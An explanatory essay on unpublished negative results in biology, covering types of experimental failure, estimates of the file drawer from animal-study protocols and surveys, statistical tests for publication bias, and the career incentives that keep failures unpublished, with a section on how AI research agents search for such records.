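# Unpublished Negative Results in Biology and What AI Agents Can Learn About Failure

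## What counts as a negative result in biology?

Most experiments in biology fail in one way or another, and biologists publish few of the failures. A cell line dies, or a drug doesn't help patients, and the laboratory moves on. A student or AI system that learns biology from journals therefore learns mainly what worked.

"Negative result" is an umbrella term for any experimental outcome that does not deliver what the experimenters sought, though usage varies. López-Cano and Garcia-Alamino (2026), in *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery*, use "negative" only for findings that go against the hypothesis, "neutral" or "null" for the absence of a statistically significant difference, and "inconclusive" for evidence too imprecise to support a conclusion. Their scheme suits clinical trials, which begin with a hypothesis and end with a comparison. Many failed laboratory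 experiments never reach a comparison, and "it failed" can mean at least five different things in a laboratory.

### Five meanings of "it failed"

Protein crystallisation offers examples of all five. Structural biologists usually work out a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, so they first need to grow the crystal. This is largely trial and error. They mix tiny drops of purified protein with hundreds of different solutions of salts, buffers and polymers, wait for days or weeks, and look at the drops under a microscope. Suppose a laboratory wants to crystallise a harmless enzyme from baker's yeast.

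Nearly all the failures in a protein crystallisation project will be discarded conditions, the solutions tried and dropped before one works. *On the need for an international effort to capture, share and use crystallization screening data* (Newman, Bolton and colleagues, 2012) cites a run in which one centre tested 96 proteins against 1,536 solutions each. About 150,000 drops gave 277 promising crystals, so the base rate, or share of attempts that succeed, was about 0.2 per cent per drop. But 36 of the 96 proteins crystallised at least once, a base rate of 38 per cent per protein, so anyone reporting how often crystallisation fails has to specify whether they are counting drops or proteins. *Lessons from ten years of crystallization experiments at the SGC* (Ng, Dekker and colleagues, 2016) reports that 52 per cent of the 700 structures published by the SGC, a research centre in Oxford, came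 from crystals taken straight from the first screen. The others needed optimisation, a further round of small adjustments that produced more discarded conditions.

A record of failed crystallisation trials would help other laboratories decide which conditions to avoid and roughly how long to keep trying before altering the protein. Readers would need to interpret it carefully, because a drop that stays clear may be too dilute to crystallise, or concentrated enough but yet to form a crystal. It may even contain a perfect crystal that nobody can see because it bends light exactly as the surrounding liquid does.

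A technical failure is an experiment whose procedure did not work, so its result is weak evidence about the hypothesis. *Crystallization screening* (Luft, Newman and Snell, 2014) explains that small amounts of some impurities can stop a protein from crystallising. A protein that carries a phosphate group on only some of its copies can also look pure in the standard test while being a mixture. If the yeast enzyme was in that state, several hundred empty drops provide no evidence about the solutions. Experimenters guard against technical failures with positive controls, which are tests that should succeed. Lysozyme, an egg-white protein that crystallises readily, would expose a faulty robot or a spoiled solution, but not a bad batch of the enzyme. A report that no crystals formed is nearly useless to the next laboratory unless it also identifies a cause to check for, such as partial phosphorylation.

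A null result is the outcome of a sound experiment that does not support the hypothesis tested. Suppose the laboratory now has a solution that gives crystals in one drop out of five and wants to know whether adding ground seaweed would help. *Improved Success of Sparse Matrix Protein Crystallization Screening with Heterogeneous Nucleating Agents* (2007) reported that lysozyme crystallised in 92 per cent of drops with a full dose of dried seaweed and in 33 per cent with a fiftieth of that dose. The laboratory decides beforehand that a gain of less than ten percentage points would not be worthwhile. It sets up 300 drops with seaweed and 300 without, and finds crystals in 63 and 60 of them respectively. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −4 to +6 points. The whole interval lies inside the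 ten-point margin, so other laboratories could leave out the seaweed, at least for this enzyme. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends this kind of reasoning, called equivalence testing, to biologists because it supports the claim that any effect is too small to matter.

If the experiment had only 20 drops of each sort, with 5 crystals against 4, a conventional significance test would again show "no significant difference", but the interval would run from about −17 to +27 points. The seaweed might be harmful, or it might more than double the yield. This would be an inconclusive result from an underpowered study. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a ten-point gain, power was about 80 per cent with 300 drops of each sort, but it would be at most about 10 per cent with 20. *Replication of null results*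 (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a study with 80 per cent power misses a real effect one time in five.

Papers often confuse these two outcomes. Halsey estimates that around half of papers wrongly present a non-significant result as "no effect", so neither a person nor an AI agent can assume that phrase is accurate. An inconclusive study still helps the next group decide how large its own study should be. Research on crystals grown in orbit has long had this problem. *Microgravity protein crystallization* (2015) describes a comparison between a few flights' worth of mostly unrepeated trials and the best crystals anyone has grown on Earth, so a disappointing flight does little to settle whether crystals grow better in orbit.

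The fifth meaning is a failed replication. Another laboratory follows the published recipe for the yeast enzyme and gets no crystals. The original claim may be wrong, but differences between laboratories in purification, reagents and technique can also strongly affect whether a published condition works, according to *The Biological Macromolecule Crystallization Database and NASA Protein Crystal Growth Archive* (1996). Chance matters too, because the first step in forming a crystal is random. If a recipe works in three drops out of ten, a laboratory that sets up four drops has about a one in four chance of seeing no crystals. With twenty drops, that chance falls below one in a thousand. A report of a failed replication therefore has to include the number of attempts and whatever the second laboratory did differently.

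Replication projects have mostly retested positive results. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (2021) criticizes a large effort to repeat cancer experiments for this. Only 22 of the 158 effects examined were null in the original papers, and those papers' other results were mostly positive. How often published negative results would replicate is therefore largely unknown.

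Researchers disagree about which negative results belong in the record. Newman and colleagues hold that an experiment has truly failed only when it yields no information, and they want crystallographers to keep every outcome. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024), who study animal behaviour, argue in *Beyond the null* that journals should publish only those negative findings that are probably true. They point out that years of experiments led researchers to conclude that chimpanzees cannot grasp what others know. Those tests relied on cooperation, and the chimpanzees passed when somebody devised a competitive one. They also doubt the usual argument for publishing everything, that failures teach others what to avoid, because a failed study usually has several possible causes and nobody can say which one to avoid. Both positions make sense in their own fields. Crystallisation drops are cheap and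 fairly standard, and a pattern can emerge from a hundred thousand of them even when each one is ambiguous, but a behavioural study with eight animals is too small for that.

### The file drawer

The best-known name for unpublished negative results, the "file drawer problem", comes from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Rosenthal (1979) noted that researchers had suspected since at least 1959 that published studies were a biased sample of the studies people carry out. As an extreme case, he described a field that studies only effects that do not exist. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time, so about 5 per cent of the field's studies would still pass the test. If journals published only those, every published result would be a false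 alarm, and the other 95 per cent of studies would sit in file drawers "back at the lab". Rosenthal also offered a way to calculate how many filed null results it would take to make a published conclusion no longer significant.

The file drawer is the body of completed work that nobody published. Work ends up there because of publication bias, the tendency for a study's outcome to affect whether it gets published. People often use the two terms as synonyms, as Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025) do in *Ending publication bias*, a consensus statement by 43 researchers, editors and funders. They regard the bias as deep-seated but uneven across disciplines, and acknowledge critics who think its extent or harm has been overstated.

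Rosenthal's file drawer held finished studies, so it fits psychology better than a crystallisation laboratory, where discarded drops were never studies in that sense. Curry and colleagues observe that investigators often lose confidence in a line of work, sometimes for good reason, before they have checked it as rigorously as they would check a success. *The current approach to initial crystallization screening of proteins is under-sampled* (2013) covers 94 published structures that came from more than four million drops set up at one institute between 2002 and 2009. Even if biologists published every finished study in their file drawers, most of what is in their notebooks would remain unpublished.

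### What someone could have written down

Some laboratory knowledge is also missing from journals because it is hard to write down. The sociologist Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group of Glasgow physicists who wanted to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal comes to rest. This is expressed as a quality factor, Q, which is higher for crystals that vibrate longer. For about twenty years a Moscow team had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸, while nobody in the West had got beyond about 5 × 10⁷. The Glasgow group passed 10⁸ in June 1999, after a Moscow physicist had twice come to work with them. Some of what he taught them could have been written in a paper, such as using a very short suspension thread. They also picked up his sense of which small adjustment to try next, and the team's leader recalled that they hardly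 needed words for it.

That second sort is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Collins defines the term more broadly to include "concealed knowledge", the tricks that a laboratory keeps to itself or that a journal has no room for. An unpublished negative result is concealed knowledge, because somebody could have written it down in a sentence but did not.

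The sapphire story includes a negative result that could be passed on by email, without an apprenticeship. Between visits, the Glasgow group spent three weeks testing a piece of crystal the visitor had left them. They tried twenty suspension arrangements and never measured a quality factor above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had told them. For the yeast enzyme, the list of failed solutions is like the notebook entry, while a technician's feeling that a protein sample "looks wrong" may be closer to the visitor's touch. Collins notes that scientists learn to spell out some of their habits as they come to understand them, so some of this knowledge can later be written down.

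### How an AI system meets the literature

A notebook entry can reach an AI system only as data, through either training or retrieval. In training, developers of a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, and that text includes scientific papers. The model keeps a compressed impression of the text, called parametric knowledge, but cannot reliably trace what it learned to a source. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when someone asks a question. *SearchArt* (2026) uses this contrast to distinguish research agents from conventional language models. If the journals contain few failures, both routes provide little information about them. A newly posted record of failures can be available for retrieval the same day, whereas training on it has to wait for the next model.

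A deep research agent is an AI system that searches, reads and combines many sources over many steps to answer a question. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing a report. If asked what has already failed with the yeast enzyme, an agent might first divide the search into known structures of related proteins, doctoral theses and deposited screening data, then write queries for each.

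*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent's exploration to three actions. "Search" returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets. "Fetch" returns the content of one page. The agent adds each result to its history and chooses again, until it picks "stop" and writes its answer from the evidence it has gathered. In one such system, *MuninAI* (2026), the agent collects roughly 100 candidate sources and reads 25 to 30 of them in full. It follows the references in those papers one step further, and it marks each citation in the final report to show whether it read the full text, the abstract or a snippet.

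That label matters for failures because a sentence about an abandoned condition is more likely to appear in a methods section or supplement than in an abstract. The errors that Yu and colleagues catalogue include relying on snippets without opening the page, stopping too early, and filling gaps in the evidence from parametric knowledge. Some agent designs may make the last error worse. In *DAGent* (2026), the instructions for dead ends tell the agent to "Assume a discoverable answer exists and exhaust all reasonable avenues" and to do more research wherever the evidence is weak. Persistence is sound policy for most questions, but the assumption is false for a failure that nobody posted. The agent should then report that it found no record, which doesn't mean that nobody tried.

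Even if the records were published, an agent would still have to know what kind of failure each one described. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes three labels. Type A is a methodological failure, in which the approach was flawed. Type B is a substantive null result, in which a sound experiment had a negative outcome. Type C covers ambiguous cases, in which nobody can tell whether the failure was Type A or Type B. The well-powered seaweed experiment is clearly Type B. Lee counts an underpowered sample as Type A, and an impure protein would presumably be Type A too, although the lessons are quite different (use more drops in the first case, purify the protein in the second). A failed replication is Type B or C, depending on how well the second laboratory controlled it. Discarded conditions don't clearly fit any of the types, and Lee is wary of publishing every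 minor variation that did not work.

Lee calls the scheme preliminary and untested. The April 2026 article proposes a test but reports no results. In the test, language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials with and without classified records of related failures. An earlier paper, *When and How to Interpret Null Results in NIBS* (2018), offered criteria for sorting null results in brain stimulation research and acknowledged that some were "somewhat arbitrary". Lee also describes the failures that senior scientists absorb over a career as tacit knowledge. By the narrower definition used here, many of those failures are merely unwritten, so an agent has a better chance of learning from them.

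When a failure was never recorded, an agent would have to infer it from indirect signs. One sign is method drift, as when a laboratory switches to another buffer without publishing a reason. Another is citation decay, in which other groups cite a paper less and less over time. The strength of such a sign as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if the approach failed than if it worked. The agent's conclusions would also need to be calibrated, so that about 30 per cent of the approaches it gives a 30 per cent chance of having failed did fail. If the lack of records also hinders people who want to misuse biology, recovering the failures could increase uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system compared with doing it without one. All of this depends on whether an agent can recover knowledge of failures from outside the laboratories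 where they happened, which is still an open question.

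## How much failed work goes unpublished?

Nobody can look up all the results that went unpublished, so every figure for how many there are is an estimate. Researchers have made these estimates by taking a list of approved studies and searching for the resulting papers, by asking scientists how much of their work they published, or by testing whether the published results look lopsided, as if others were missing. Most of the evidence comes from animal research. Estimates of the unpublished share range from about 14 per cent of experiments to 74 per cent of animals, depending on the method and on what the researchers counted.

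### Following protocols to publication

Scientists in the European Union need official approval before they experiment on live animals. The application describes the planned work and stays in an archive whether or not the work succeeds. In *Publication rate in preclinical research*, van der Naald, Wenker and colleagues (2020) followed up applications that the ethics committee at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands had approved for three departments in 2008 and 2009. Of the 87 applications they could use, 20 were for work that was never done. For the other 67, the team searched two databases for papers by every investigator named, and two reviewers independently matched papers to protocols by species, research question and procedure.

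A search found at least one full paper for 46 per cent of the 67 protocols, or 60 per cent when conference abstracts were counted. Later papers are unlikely to change these figures much, because first publications had levelled off about five years after approval and a repeat search in 2019 found no new ones.

The publication rate was much lower when measured by animals instead of projects. Researchers had used 5,590 animals in the 67 projects, and the publications described 26 per cent of them. The 40 projects with a paper or abstract had used 4,402 animals, and these projects account for about seven in ten of the animals that went unreported. A project can therefore count as published while most of its experiments go unreported. The animal count is less certain than the project count, because laboratories often combine animals from several applications in one paper.

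Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues (2019), in *Publication rates in animal research*, drew a random sample of 210 protocols from two German university medical centres, all with approvals that ended between 2007 and 2013. They could confirm that the experiments had taken place for only 158 protocols. Of these, 67 per cent had led to at least one publication, or 58 per cent if doctoral theses are excluded. Among the other 52, the rate was 46 per cent, presumably because some of that work never happened. Like the Utrecht figures, the German ones are generous, because a protocol counted as published even if only one of its experiments appeared in a single publication.

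The search may miss some papers. Deutsch, Heider and colleagues (2021), in *Web-based survey among animal researchers on publication practices*, checked for this by writing to the researchers responsible for the German protocols. With their answers, the number of studies known to have taken place rose to 172 and the publication rate to 70 per cent. Only about half of the researchers replied, so the true rate may be higher. The original search had found no publication for 58 of the 172 studies. Researchers answered for 28 of those, and eight of the 28 had been published. If the same proportion of the 30 studies with no reply had been published, the rate would be about 75 per cent. The proportion may be lower, because researchers who had published had more reason to reply.

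Approval is also a poor guide to which experiments were done. Bruckner, Wieschowski and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement challenges and causes of incomplete results reporting of biomedical animal studies*, interviewed 18 people, most of them animal researchers in Germany. Applicants there routinely describe more experiments than they expect to do, because they have to specify everything months in advance and want room to change course. One interviewee said that early results can make later groups of animals unnecessary, so a laboratory might use only 30 per cent of the animals it was approved to use. Sometimes funding falls through after approval and no experiments are done.

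The Utrecht animal count avoids this problem because it started from the animals that researchers actually used. Counting experiments is harder. An outsider would have to work through every amendment to an application, sometimes dozens, and would still have no record of which planned experiments the laboratory dropped. This is unfortunate for anyone who hopes to learn from failures, because they usually need to know about a single experiment.

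The most recent figure is lower than any of these. Yi, Ruan and Wang (*BMC Veterinary Research*, 2026) examined 272 protocols registered in a Dutch and a German registry of animal studies by the end of 2024. Of 97 experiments completed on schedule, 23 (24 per cent) had been published in full. Many of the rest may have needed more time, because both registries are young and half of the Utrecht projects that published took more than two years to get from approval to a first paper or abstract.

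### Asking the researchers

Surveys can cover work that no archive lists, including work at companies. But respondents answer from memory, and people who care about the problem are more likely to reply.

For *Publication Bias in Laboratory Animal Research* (2012), ter Riet, Korevaar and colleagues surveyed 454 animal researchers in the Netherlands. The respondents' median estimate was that about 50 per cent of animal experiments are published. For experiments they had taken part in themselves, the median was 80 per cent. Ter Riet and colleagues compare this difference to surveys in which 90 per cent of drivers rate themselves as better than average. They also suspect that their questionnaire influenced the answers, because its introduction mentioned a figure of 50 per cent and respondents may have stayed close to it. If so, the true figure could be nearer 80 per cent.

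The survey also included 21 employees of for-profit organisations, whose median guess was that 10 per cent of animal experiments at such organisations are published. The middle half of their guesses ran from 5 to 50 per cent. Companies plausibly publish less than universities, but 21 guesses are not enough to tell how much less. Between 14 and 24 per cent of the researchers who received the survey returned it.

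A later international survey, *Attitudes towards animal study registries and their characteristics* (Wieschowski, Laser and colleagues, 2020), had an even lower response rate, about 7 per cent. The 413 animal researchers who completed it reported that 25 per cent of their own experiments from the previous three years were unpublished. As in the earlier survey, they guessed a higher figure for other people's work, here 35 per cent. Respondents' figures for their own work are hard to reconcile with the archives. If only 46 to 58 per cent of protocols lead to even one journal article, it is unlikely that 75 or 80 per cent of individual experiments reach a journal.

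The largest survey, *The state of null results* (Springer Nature, 2025), gathered answers about null results in particular from 11,069 researchers in all disciplines. Its percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different groups.

| Group | Number of people | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 11,069 | 53% had worked on a project with mostly or only null results (60% in biology) |
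| Respondents with null results | 7,057 | 68% had shared them in some way or tried to; 30% had submitted a manuscript based on them to a journal |
| Respondents who had submitted one | 2,119 | 58% said the journal accepted their latest such manuscript; 37% said it was rejected |

The 58 per cent is therefore the acceptance rate among people who submitted a null manuscript. Of everyone in the second row, 17 per cent had a null manuscript accepted at their latest attempt. The second row is puzzling because 7,057 people are 64 per cent of the sample, not 53 per cent.

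The 17 per cent is a share of researchers, so somebody with ten null projects and one paper about them counts as having published. The share of null results that reach a journal could therefore be much smaller. Springer Nature also counted inconclusive results as null, and it acknowledges that people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. The survey shows that many researchers with null results never send them to a journal, but it doesn't measure how many null results there are.

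### Signs of gaps in the published results

Statistical tests can look for signs of unpublished results without relying on an archive or anyone's memory. They work on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same question into one average. The usual starting point is a funnel plot, a graph with a point for each experiment. The horizontal axis shows the size of the effect and the vertical axis shows the precision. Precise experiments should cluster around the true effect at the top, and imprecise ones should scatter to both sides lower down, forming an upside-down funnel. If researchers have left small experiments with disappointing results unpublished, one of the lower corners will be empty.

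Egger's test measures this. For each experiment, the analyst divides the effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and plots the result against the precision, which is one divided by the standard error. If all the experiments estimate the same effect, the points should lie near a straight line through the origin whose slope is that effect. When imprecise experiments report effects that are too large, the line crosses the vertical axis above zero.

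Unlike either of these, trim-and-fill, devised by the statisticians Duval and Tweedie, estimates the number of missing studies. Suppose seven laboratories test a drug on rats after a stroke and measure how much it shrinks the infarct, the area of dead brain tissue. Three large experiments find reductions of 14, 20 and 26 per cent, and four small ones find 5, 35, 50 and 70 per cent. The large experiments are more precise, so each gets four times the weight of a small one, and the weighted average is 25 per cent.

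The analyst ranks the seven results by their distance from 25, with the nearest first, and adds up the ranks of those that lie above it. These are 26, 35, 50 and 70, which have ranks 1, 3, 6 and 7, so the sum T is 17. If the results were evenly spread, T would be about 14. For n results, the estimated number missing is

(4T − n(n + 1)) / (2n − 1)

which here is (68 − 56) / 13, or 0.92. Rounded, that is one missing study. The analyst then sets aside the most extreme result, the 70, on the grounds that its counterpart on the other side is missing. Without it the average is 22. The analyst ranks all seven results again by their distance from 22, and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing.

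| Round | Results set aside | Average of the rest | T | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 25% | 17 | 0.92, rounded to 1 |
| 2 | 70 | 22% | 19 | 1.54, rounded to 2 |
| 3 | 50 and 70 | 20% | 20 | 1.85, rounded to 2 |

After trimming, the analyst puts the 50 and the 70 back and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the centre, 20. The 50 is 30 points above the centre, so its mirror image goes at −10, representing an experiment in which the drug made the damage worse. The mirror image of the 70 goes at −30. The average of all nine values is 20 per cent, so the published average of 25 per cent overstated the benefit by a quarter.

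The two added experiments are invented, and the method would have added them whatever had made the plot lopsided. The laboratories that found 50 and 70 per cent may have used a higher dose, in which case their results would be right and there would be no unpublished experiments.

Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies*, applied all three methods to 1,359 real experiments, which tested 16 stroke treatments on nearly 20,000 animals. Using trim-and-fill, they estimated that another 214 experiments were missing, or 14 per cent of the presumed total. Including these reduced the average benefit from 31.3 to 23.8 per cent, so the available results overstated it by 31 per cent. The correction varied widely by treatment. For oestrogens the estimated benefit fell from 26.7 to 11.9 per cent, while for melatonin it fell only from 42.1 to 41.0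 per cent.

Sena and colleagues looked for other causes of the asymmetry. Poorly designed experiments tend to exaggerate effects, for example, and would distort the plot if they were also less precise, but precision and quality were unrelated in these data. Sena and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. They also warn that the methods are not robust enough to give a reliable corrected effect for any single treatment, which applies to the oestrogen figure discussed later.

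Egger's test found asymmetry for all 16 treatments, but trim-and-fill found it for only ten. The other six had fewer publications, so trim-and-fill may have lacked the power to detect it. For one of those six, the drug NXY-059, trim-and-fill estimated no missing experiments, but a separate review of the drug found four unpublished experiments, two of them with neutral results.

The estimate of 14 per cent is far below the share of protocols without a paper in Utrecht or Germany, but all these figures could be right. Trim-and-fill can detect missing results only if they make the funnel plot asymmetrical. If experiments go unpublished because a postdoc left, results will be missing from both sides and the plot will stay symmetrical. The method also misses many technical failures because they never produce an effect size.

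Tests for excess significance compare the number of significant results with the number expected from the studies' statistical power. If 20 experiments each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, about six should succeed. Fifteen successes would be suspicious, since chance would produce that many less than once in 10,000 times. But calculating power requires the size of the true effect, which analysts usually have to estimate from the same published results. If those results are inflated, the power will look too high and part of the excess will disappear. An excess also doesn't prove that any study is missing, because it could come from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is significant. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, counts p-hacking among the main causes of failed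 replications.

In the stroke data, only 2 per cent of publications reported no significant effect on infarct size. The publications contained two or three experiments each on average. Three independent experiments with 80 per cent power would all miss a real effect less than 1 per cent of the time, so 2 per cent would be unremarkable. With 40 per cent power, they would all miss it about 20 per cent of the time. Sena and colleagues describe most animal studies as substantially underpowered, so the 2 per cent is hard to explain without some selection. Van der Naald and colleagues cite research in animal neurology more broadly that found far more significant benefits than expected. They also report that 46 to 62 per cent of systematic reviews of animal studies find evidence of publication bias.

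### Unpublished does not mean negative

The 33 per cent of German studies without a publication did not necessarily have negative results, because a publication rate cannot tell us which results went unpublished. Suppose researchers run 100 studies, half with positive results and half with negative ones, and publish 60. If the outcome makes no difference, they publish 30 of each, and half of the literature is positive. If publication bias leads them to publish all 50 positive studies and only ten negative ones, 83 per cent of the literature is positive.

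German researchers gave Deutsch and colleagues reasons for 15 protocols with no publication, and their answers fit this. Six studies had problems with their methods, so these were probably technical failures. Another six were never carried out, two were not finished, and one answer mentioned patents. Nobody cited a null result. Fifteen answers are too few to settle anything, and at Utrecht a lack of statistical significance was among the most common explanations. Still, some approved protocols have no publication because the study never took place, so they contain no failure to learn from. The 33 per cent excludes them because it covers only studies known to have gone ahead, but a count of all approved protocols would wrongly treat them as missing results.

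Some negative results are published after a delay. One researcher interviewed by Bruckner and colleagues held one back after finishing a doctorate, then used it two years later as a control in a more ambitious paper. Anyone looking for failed experiments would have trouble recognising it there.

Systematic reviews are a useful comparison because reviewers work from papers and can't lose animals to an equipment failure. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025) traced 1,365 registered plans for reviews of animal studies and found that 51 per cent had led to a published review. Publication bias may partly explain why the rest were unpublished, but the paper also suggests lack of time, lack of money and changed priorities. If about half of these desk-based projects go unpublished, a similar rate for animal experiments is weak evidence that bad results are to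 blame.

### How serious is the problem?

Daniele Fanelli, who studies bias in science, argued in 2018 that talk of a crisis is at least partly misguided. Fanelli interpreted the evidence as showing that problems with reproducibility and integrity are real and vary greatly between fields, but are not growing and do not distort most of the literature. Silvertown and McConway had already asked in the ecology journal *Oikos* in 1997 whether publication bias leads to biased science.

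Unpublished results do not necessarily distort a field's conclusions. They may resemble the published ones, or correcting for them may leave the conclusion unchanged. There is some evidence for both. Sena and colleagues cite a study of abstracts from a gastroenterology conference, in which basic science projects were equally likely to be published whether their findings were positive, neutral or negative. However, researchers had already chosen to present those projects, so the study could not detect any earlier filtering. Sena and colleagues also cite work in ecology and evolution that found publication bias in 40 per cent of meta-analyses, but estimated that adjusting for it might have changed the conclusions in only about a third of cases.

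On the other side are counts of positive results, including some well-known ones by Fanelli himself. Ellis reports that the share of papers that supported their hypothesis ranged from 70 per cent in one field to 92 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. In another sample, of 4,656 papers from many disciplines, that share rose by more than 20 per cent between 1990 and 2007. Ellis rejects the explanation that scientists are getting better at choosing hypotheses, because better hypotheses should replicate well and large replication projects have found that many published effects do not. This is a good argument for fields where such projects exist, which are mainly psychology, the social sciences and cancer biology.

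The stroke studies suggest that bias can be large enough to mislead people deciding whether to test a drug on patients. They are weak grounds for assuming the same distortion throughout biology, and Fanelli seems right on that point. But the dispute is about whether the literature's conclusions are wrong. For someone who wants to know what other laboratories have already tried, the 74 per cent of Utrecht animals that never appeared in print are a loss even if including them would not have changed any average.

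Direct evidence is thinnest for molecular and cell biology, where much of biology's everyday failure happens. The German protocols are only indirect evidence because they were all for animal studies. Their publication rate was 68 per cent for basic research and 65 per cent for preclinical research, which tests possible treatments. Cell biologists can usually begin an experiment without applying to a committee that keeps a file on it, so there is seldom a list of experiments to count. Automated crystallisation is an exception because the equipment can log every drop. Cell biologists probably publish a smaller share of their experiments than animal researchers do, since each attempt is cheap and needs little justification beforehand, but this is inferred from how the work is organised and not from a count.

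## Why do failures stay in the laboratory?

Failed experiments usually go unpublished because researchers never submit the results, according to BioMed Central's account of a workshop on animal research. Editors still influence this, because researchers decide what to write up partly by guessing what a journal will accept. But the first decision comes in the laboratory, when someone has to work out what went wrong.

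### The idea or the procedure?

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from prominent cancer papers. Its staff wrote down what went wrong, which few laboratories do. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to test a drug on mice with cancer. The team injected the mice with tumour cells engineered to glow and planned to start the drug once the glow reached a set brightness. The mice became ill, so the cells had taken hold, but the glow never appeared, so the test could not begin. The team then selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a better timetable, and finished the experiment.

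Another team, trying to check a claim about how brain tumours grow, needed at least 80 per cent of its cells to carry an added gene before it could put them into mice. It never reached that level, even with new cells, new DNA and advice from the original researchers. It gave up as the costs rose, without testing the claim.

In most laboratories that second story would have ended as a few pages in a notebook. "We couldn't get the gene into enough cells" is not much of a paper, though the next laboratory would want to know it. Bik (2024) writes in *Publishing negative results is good for science* that notebooks and "laboratory basements are filled with negative results". The project did publish its unfinished work, and *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers whose replications were never fully completed, including four where work began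 and stopped without any result.

An experiment that runs smoothly can still mislead. Many fish see ultraviolet light and use it to choose mates, but Schweinfurth and Frommen point out that people, who can't see it, tend to leave it out of their experiments. A student might then conclude that the fish ignore visual signals. Crows and ravens are more likely to attempt and solve a task when they know the experimenter. To trust a null result, the student has to think of and rule out explanations like these, and some will occur only to people who have worked with the species for years.

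### What it costs to prove a null

Ruling out a botched procedure still leaves the problem of sample size. Suppose a laboratory tests a drug on mice with tumours. Untreated tumours average 1,000 cubic millimetres with a standard deviation of 300, and the laboratory decides that a difference of less than 150 would not matter. It treats eight mice, leaves eight untreated, and finds that the two averages are exactly equal. No null result could look cleaner. Yet the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends in each direction by

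t × s × √(2/n) = 1.76 × 300 × √(2/8) = 264 mm³

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of mice in each group, and t is a multiplier that depends on the sample size. The drug might shrink tumours by a quarter, or enlarge them by as much, and the experiment could easily have come out this way.

The same 16 mice would have been enough to find a powerful drug. They gave the laboratory about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of 450 mm³, but only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting one of 150. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a useless drug makes less than 150 mm³ of difference, the laboratory would need roughly

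n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / (150/300)² ≈ 69

mice in each group. (The 1.645 comes from the 90 per cent interval and the 1.282 from the 80 per cent chance of success.) That is nearly 140 mice instead of 16, and halving the margin to 75 mm³ would quadruple the number again.

Sixteen mice is a normal size for such an experiment. In the cancer project's meta-analysis, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the median original sample was 14 for animal experiments with positive results. When the meta-analysis combined old and new data for 15 effects that the original papers had reported as null, five became statistically significant. Null results from small samples are a particular worry in toxicity tests, where "no effect" can be taken to mean "safe". According to a review that Schweinfurth and Frommen cite, only 10 to 20 per cent of animal behaviour studies have more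 than 80 per cent power.

Reviewers can add to the work of publishing a negative result. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* (2022) reports that they often ask for more control experiments when a finding is negative than when it is positive. This is defensible because a negative result may come from an inadequate study, as *A Framework for Improving the Quality of Research in the Biological Sciences* (2016) notes, and a reader can't easily tell. But reviewers sometimes raise doubts about a method only after it produces a negative result. When the cancer project planned to test a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, it could not get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers of the plan raised no concerns. After the experiment found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cell lines explained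 it and asked the team to label the result "inconclusive". Their explanation may have been right, but nobody had tested it.

The project's experiments cost about $53,000 each, and a replication took nearly four years on average, from selecting a paper to having the report accepted. A laboratory that sees no difference in 16 mice can spend similar amounts of money and time following up the result, or it can drop the idea immediately.

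### Careers and journals

Dutch animal researchers surveyed by ter Riet and colleagues did not consider lack of time an important cause of non-publication, although researchers often say they are too busy to write up failures. On a scale from 1 (totally unimportant) to 5 (very important), lack of time had a median score of 2, while non-significant results and technical problems each scored 4. Respondents rated the responsibility of supervisors, reviewers and editors at 4 and that of junior researchers at 3. However, people find time for work that is rewarded, so lack of time and lack of reward may be hard to separate.

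Researchers are rewarded more for positive results than for null ones. Curry and colleagues describe tenure and promotion committees and grant reviewers who look at the prestige of the journals a candidate has published in. Prestigious journals seldom publish null results. *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics* (2024) adds that publishing a null result can make it harder to get a fellowship or further funding, and that the head of the laboratory may not be interested. A doctoral student with a year of funding left therefore has good reason to start another project instead of writing up a null result.

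The evidence is less clear on whether null papers also attract fewer citations. Curry and colleagues cite research that found they do. Science Editor's *Shining More Light on Dark Data* (2019) says that many editors believe this "despite evidence to the contrary". Errington and colleagues cite a sample of Registered Reports that drew at least as many citations as comparable articles. Journals agree to publish Registered Reports before anyone knows the results. The papers in the sample had passed an unusually strict review of their methods, so they may not be typical nulls.

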